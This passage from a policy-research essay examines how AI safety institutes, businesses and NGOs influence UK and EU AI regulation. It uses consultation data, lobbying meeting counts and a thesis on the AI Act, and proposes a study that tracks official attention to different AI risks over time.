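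Yet ControlAI recruited more than 100 British parliamentarians with the message that does worst among the public. A private meeting gives a campaigner time to explain an unfamiliar danger, and a politician can sign a statement without having to rally the public around it. An institute can therefore influence a government with a message that would fail as a mass campaign, and tests on the public will tend to underestimate that influence.

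### Who answers consultations

The European Commission received 1,216 responses to its consultation on its AI white paper, which ran from February to June 2020. Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2024), in *AI regulation in the European Union*, analysed 505 of them, excluding private citizens, organisations outside the EU and anonymous respondents. Companies and business associations sent about 40% of the 505. Respondents scored six concerns about AI and six possible legal requirements from 1 to 5 for importance, and the researchers averaged the scores in each set.

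| Type of respondent | Concern about AI | Support for strict rules |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic institutions | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGOs | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, including trade unions and public authorities | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses were less worried and wanted laxer rules, but even they scored the legal requirements above 4. The gap between businesses and everyone else was wider in countries with a stronger commercial AI sector, which fits the French and German opposition to binding rules in November 2023.

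The consultation data can't show who got their way, because they record what organisations wanted before the Commission had proposed anything. They are even less useful for comparing near-term with catastrophic risk. The Commission's questionnaire, written two and a half years before ChatGPT was released, had already framed the problem as six concerns: danger to safety, breaches of fundamental rights, discrimination, unexplainable decisions, difficulty in getting compensation, and inaccuracy. Respondents who feared loss of human control could only express this by giving safety a high score.

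Bakiner (2023, summarised by Oldenburg and Papyshev) read 302 papers that organisations sent in reply to the draft Act itself. He found that groups described the problem differently and often disagreed with lawmakers about what AI is and how far the law should steer it. These findings reveal more about framing than the scores do, but Bakiner did not examine whose description the legislators adopted.

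*What Survives Legalisation* (Lake, 2026), a master's thesis, has gone furthest towards answering that question. Lake wrote rules to pick out sentences in 326 position papers from the 2020 consultation that expressed a view on subjects such as innovation, rights, oversight and regulatory burden. About 9% of sentences qualified. Lake grouped the organisations into six clusters by what they emphasised, then applied the same rules to the white paper and the final Act to see which clusters each text resembled.

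Every cluster resembled the Act less than it had resembled the white paper. The drop was smallest for clusters about standards, oversight and administrative duties, larger for those about rights, and largest for those about industry and innovation. Lake concludes that legal drafting filters out claims nobody can turn into an enforceable duty, whoever makes them. If so, the Future of Life Institute was wise to send the Council three draft articles in 2022 rather than a general essay.

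Some of this result was inevitable, because a white paper discusses aims and a law has to specify procedures. Lake writes that the pattern already appeared in the Commission's 2021 proposal, but the thesis compares only the white paper and the final Act, so it can't show when the change took place. The timing matters for judging institutes' influence, because they did most of their work on the Act between those two documents. The method also misses successful efforts to keep provisions out of the law. Industry appears to have lost on Lake's measure, although the large companies kept compulsory outside testing of models out of the Act.

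### Meetings, media and citations

Business sent about 40% of the consultation papers that Tallberg and colleagues analysed, but by Corporate Europe Observatory's counts for 2023 it had 67% of MEPs' registered meetings on AI and 87% of those that senior Commission officials held with outside groups. The two sources don't cover exactly the same groups and dates, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the EU's open consultations are much more balanced than its private meetings. Neither count includes which risks people discussed, so they can't show whether anyone talked about extinction at the expense of discrimination.

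Research on the media has a similar gap. Hoes and Gilardi cite an analysis of British headlines by Roe and Perkins (2023) to support the point that alarmist coverage often matches the themes of existential risk. Headlines can show what editors chose, but not whether an institute, a company or a film gave them the idea. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed a week of public warnings, but this doesn't show that the warnings caused the worry, because the same events can prompt both. McCombs and Shaw had the same problem in 1968. Oldenburg and Papyshev's comparison of the rival camps uses one manifesto from each. It is useful for showing how a frame works, but it doesn't measure how often ministers use one.

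Nobody appears to have published a systematic count of how often British or EU official documents cite these institutes. Such a count would be fairly easy to make, since parliamentary debates, committee reports and consultation papers are all online. It would also be easy to misread, because citations don't reliably measure influence. The Home Office, for example, named the Ryder Review in 2025 after ignoring its main request for three years.

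### A study that could test influence

None of the studies covered here tracks what officials write about each AI risk month by month and compares it with what the institutes were doing. To do this, researchers could collect UK and EU speeches, strategies, consultation papers, committee reports and answers to parliamentary questions from 2019 to 2026, and label every paragraph with the risks it discusses.

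*Worldwide AI ethics*, a review of 200 AI guidelines, set a precedent by labelling each document as concerned with short-term problems, long-term problems or both. Labelling whole documents is too coarse to show which risks a government prioritises, because the UK government's background paper for Bletchley would get the same "both" label as a strategy with one sentence on extinction. Two categories are also too few. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, uses a longer list by Slattery and colleagues. The experts gave harm from false information an average severity of 3.44 out of 5, almost the same as the 3.49 for AI with dangerous capabilities. They put the chance of catastrophic harm at 12.8% for false information and 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. With only two categories, a coder would have to class misinformation as a near-term harm,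 which would leave out the chance of catastrophe that the experts gave it.

Two people should label a sample of paragraphs without seeing the date or the source, and measure how often they agree. A language model could then label the rest, with further checks by hand.

The researchers would need to report numbers of paragraphs as well as shares. Suppose, as an invented example, that a department publishes 200 paragraphs on AI risk in one quarter, of which 120 concern near-term harms and ten concern catastrophe. Two quarters later it publishes 300, with 120 on near-term harms and 90 on catastrophe. The department is writing as much about near-term harms as before, so the drop in their share from 60% to 40% doesn't show that they have been crowded out. A fall from 120 paragraphs to 70 would be evidence of crowding out, particularly if newspapers were still covering those harms as much as before.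 Counts of staff and spending for each risk would be better evidence, because a department can write about a risk without devoting many resources to it.

A second set of records would list the institutes' reports, submissions, secondments and known briefings by date, with the same risk labels. A third would list company meetings, news coverage and outside events such as the release of ChatGPT, the Grok scandal and OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. Researchers could then test whether official attention to a risk rose more after an institute published on it than the events alone would predict. They should also check the months before publication, because if attention was already rising, the institute was probably following the government, as Harbour would have been on automated hiring.

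Influence is hard to measure mainly because institutes choose when to publish. Ideally, researchers could observe how official attention changed after something unconnected with policy altered an institute's output. The collapse of FTX nearly provided such a test, because it suddenly deprived several AI safety groups of money. But it happened in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the effects of the two events on official attention are hard to separate.

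Eight years also include only a handful of large shocks, so the study could detect big effects but would miss small ones. It would miss private conversations too, such as CLTR's with No 10, unless somebody reported them. To study those, researchers would still need interviews and successive drafts, and governments usually release drafts late or not at all.
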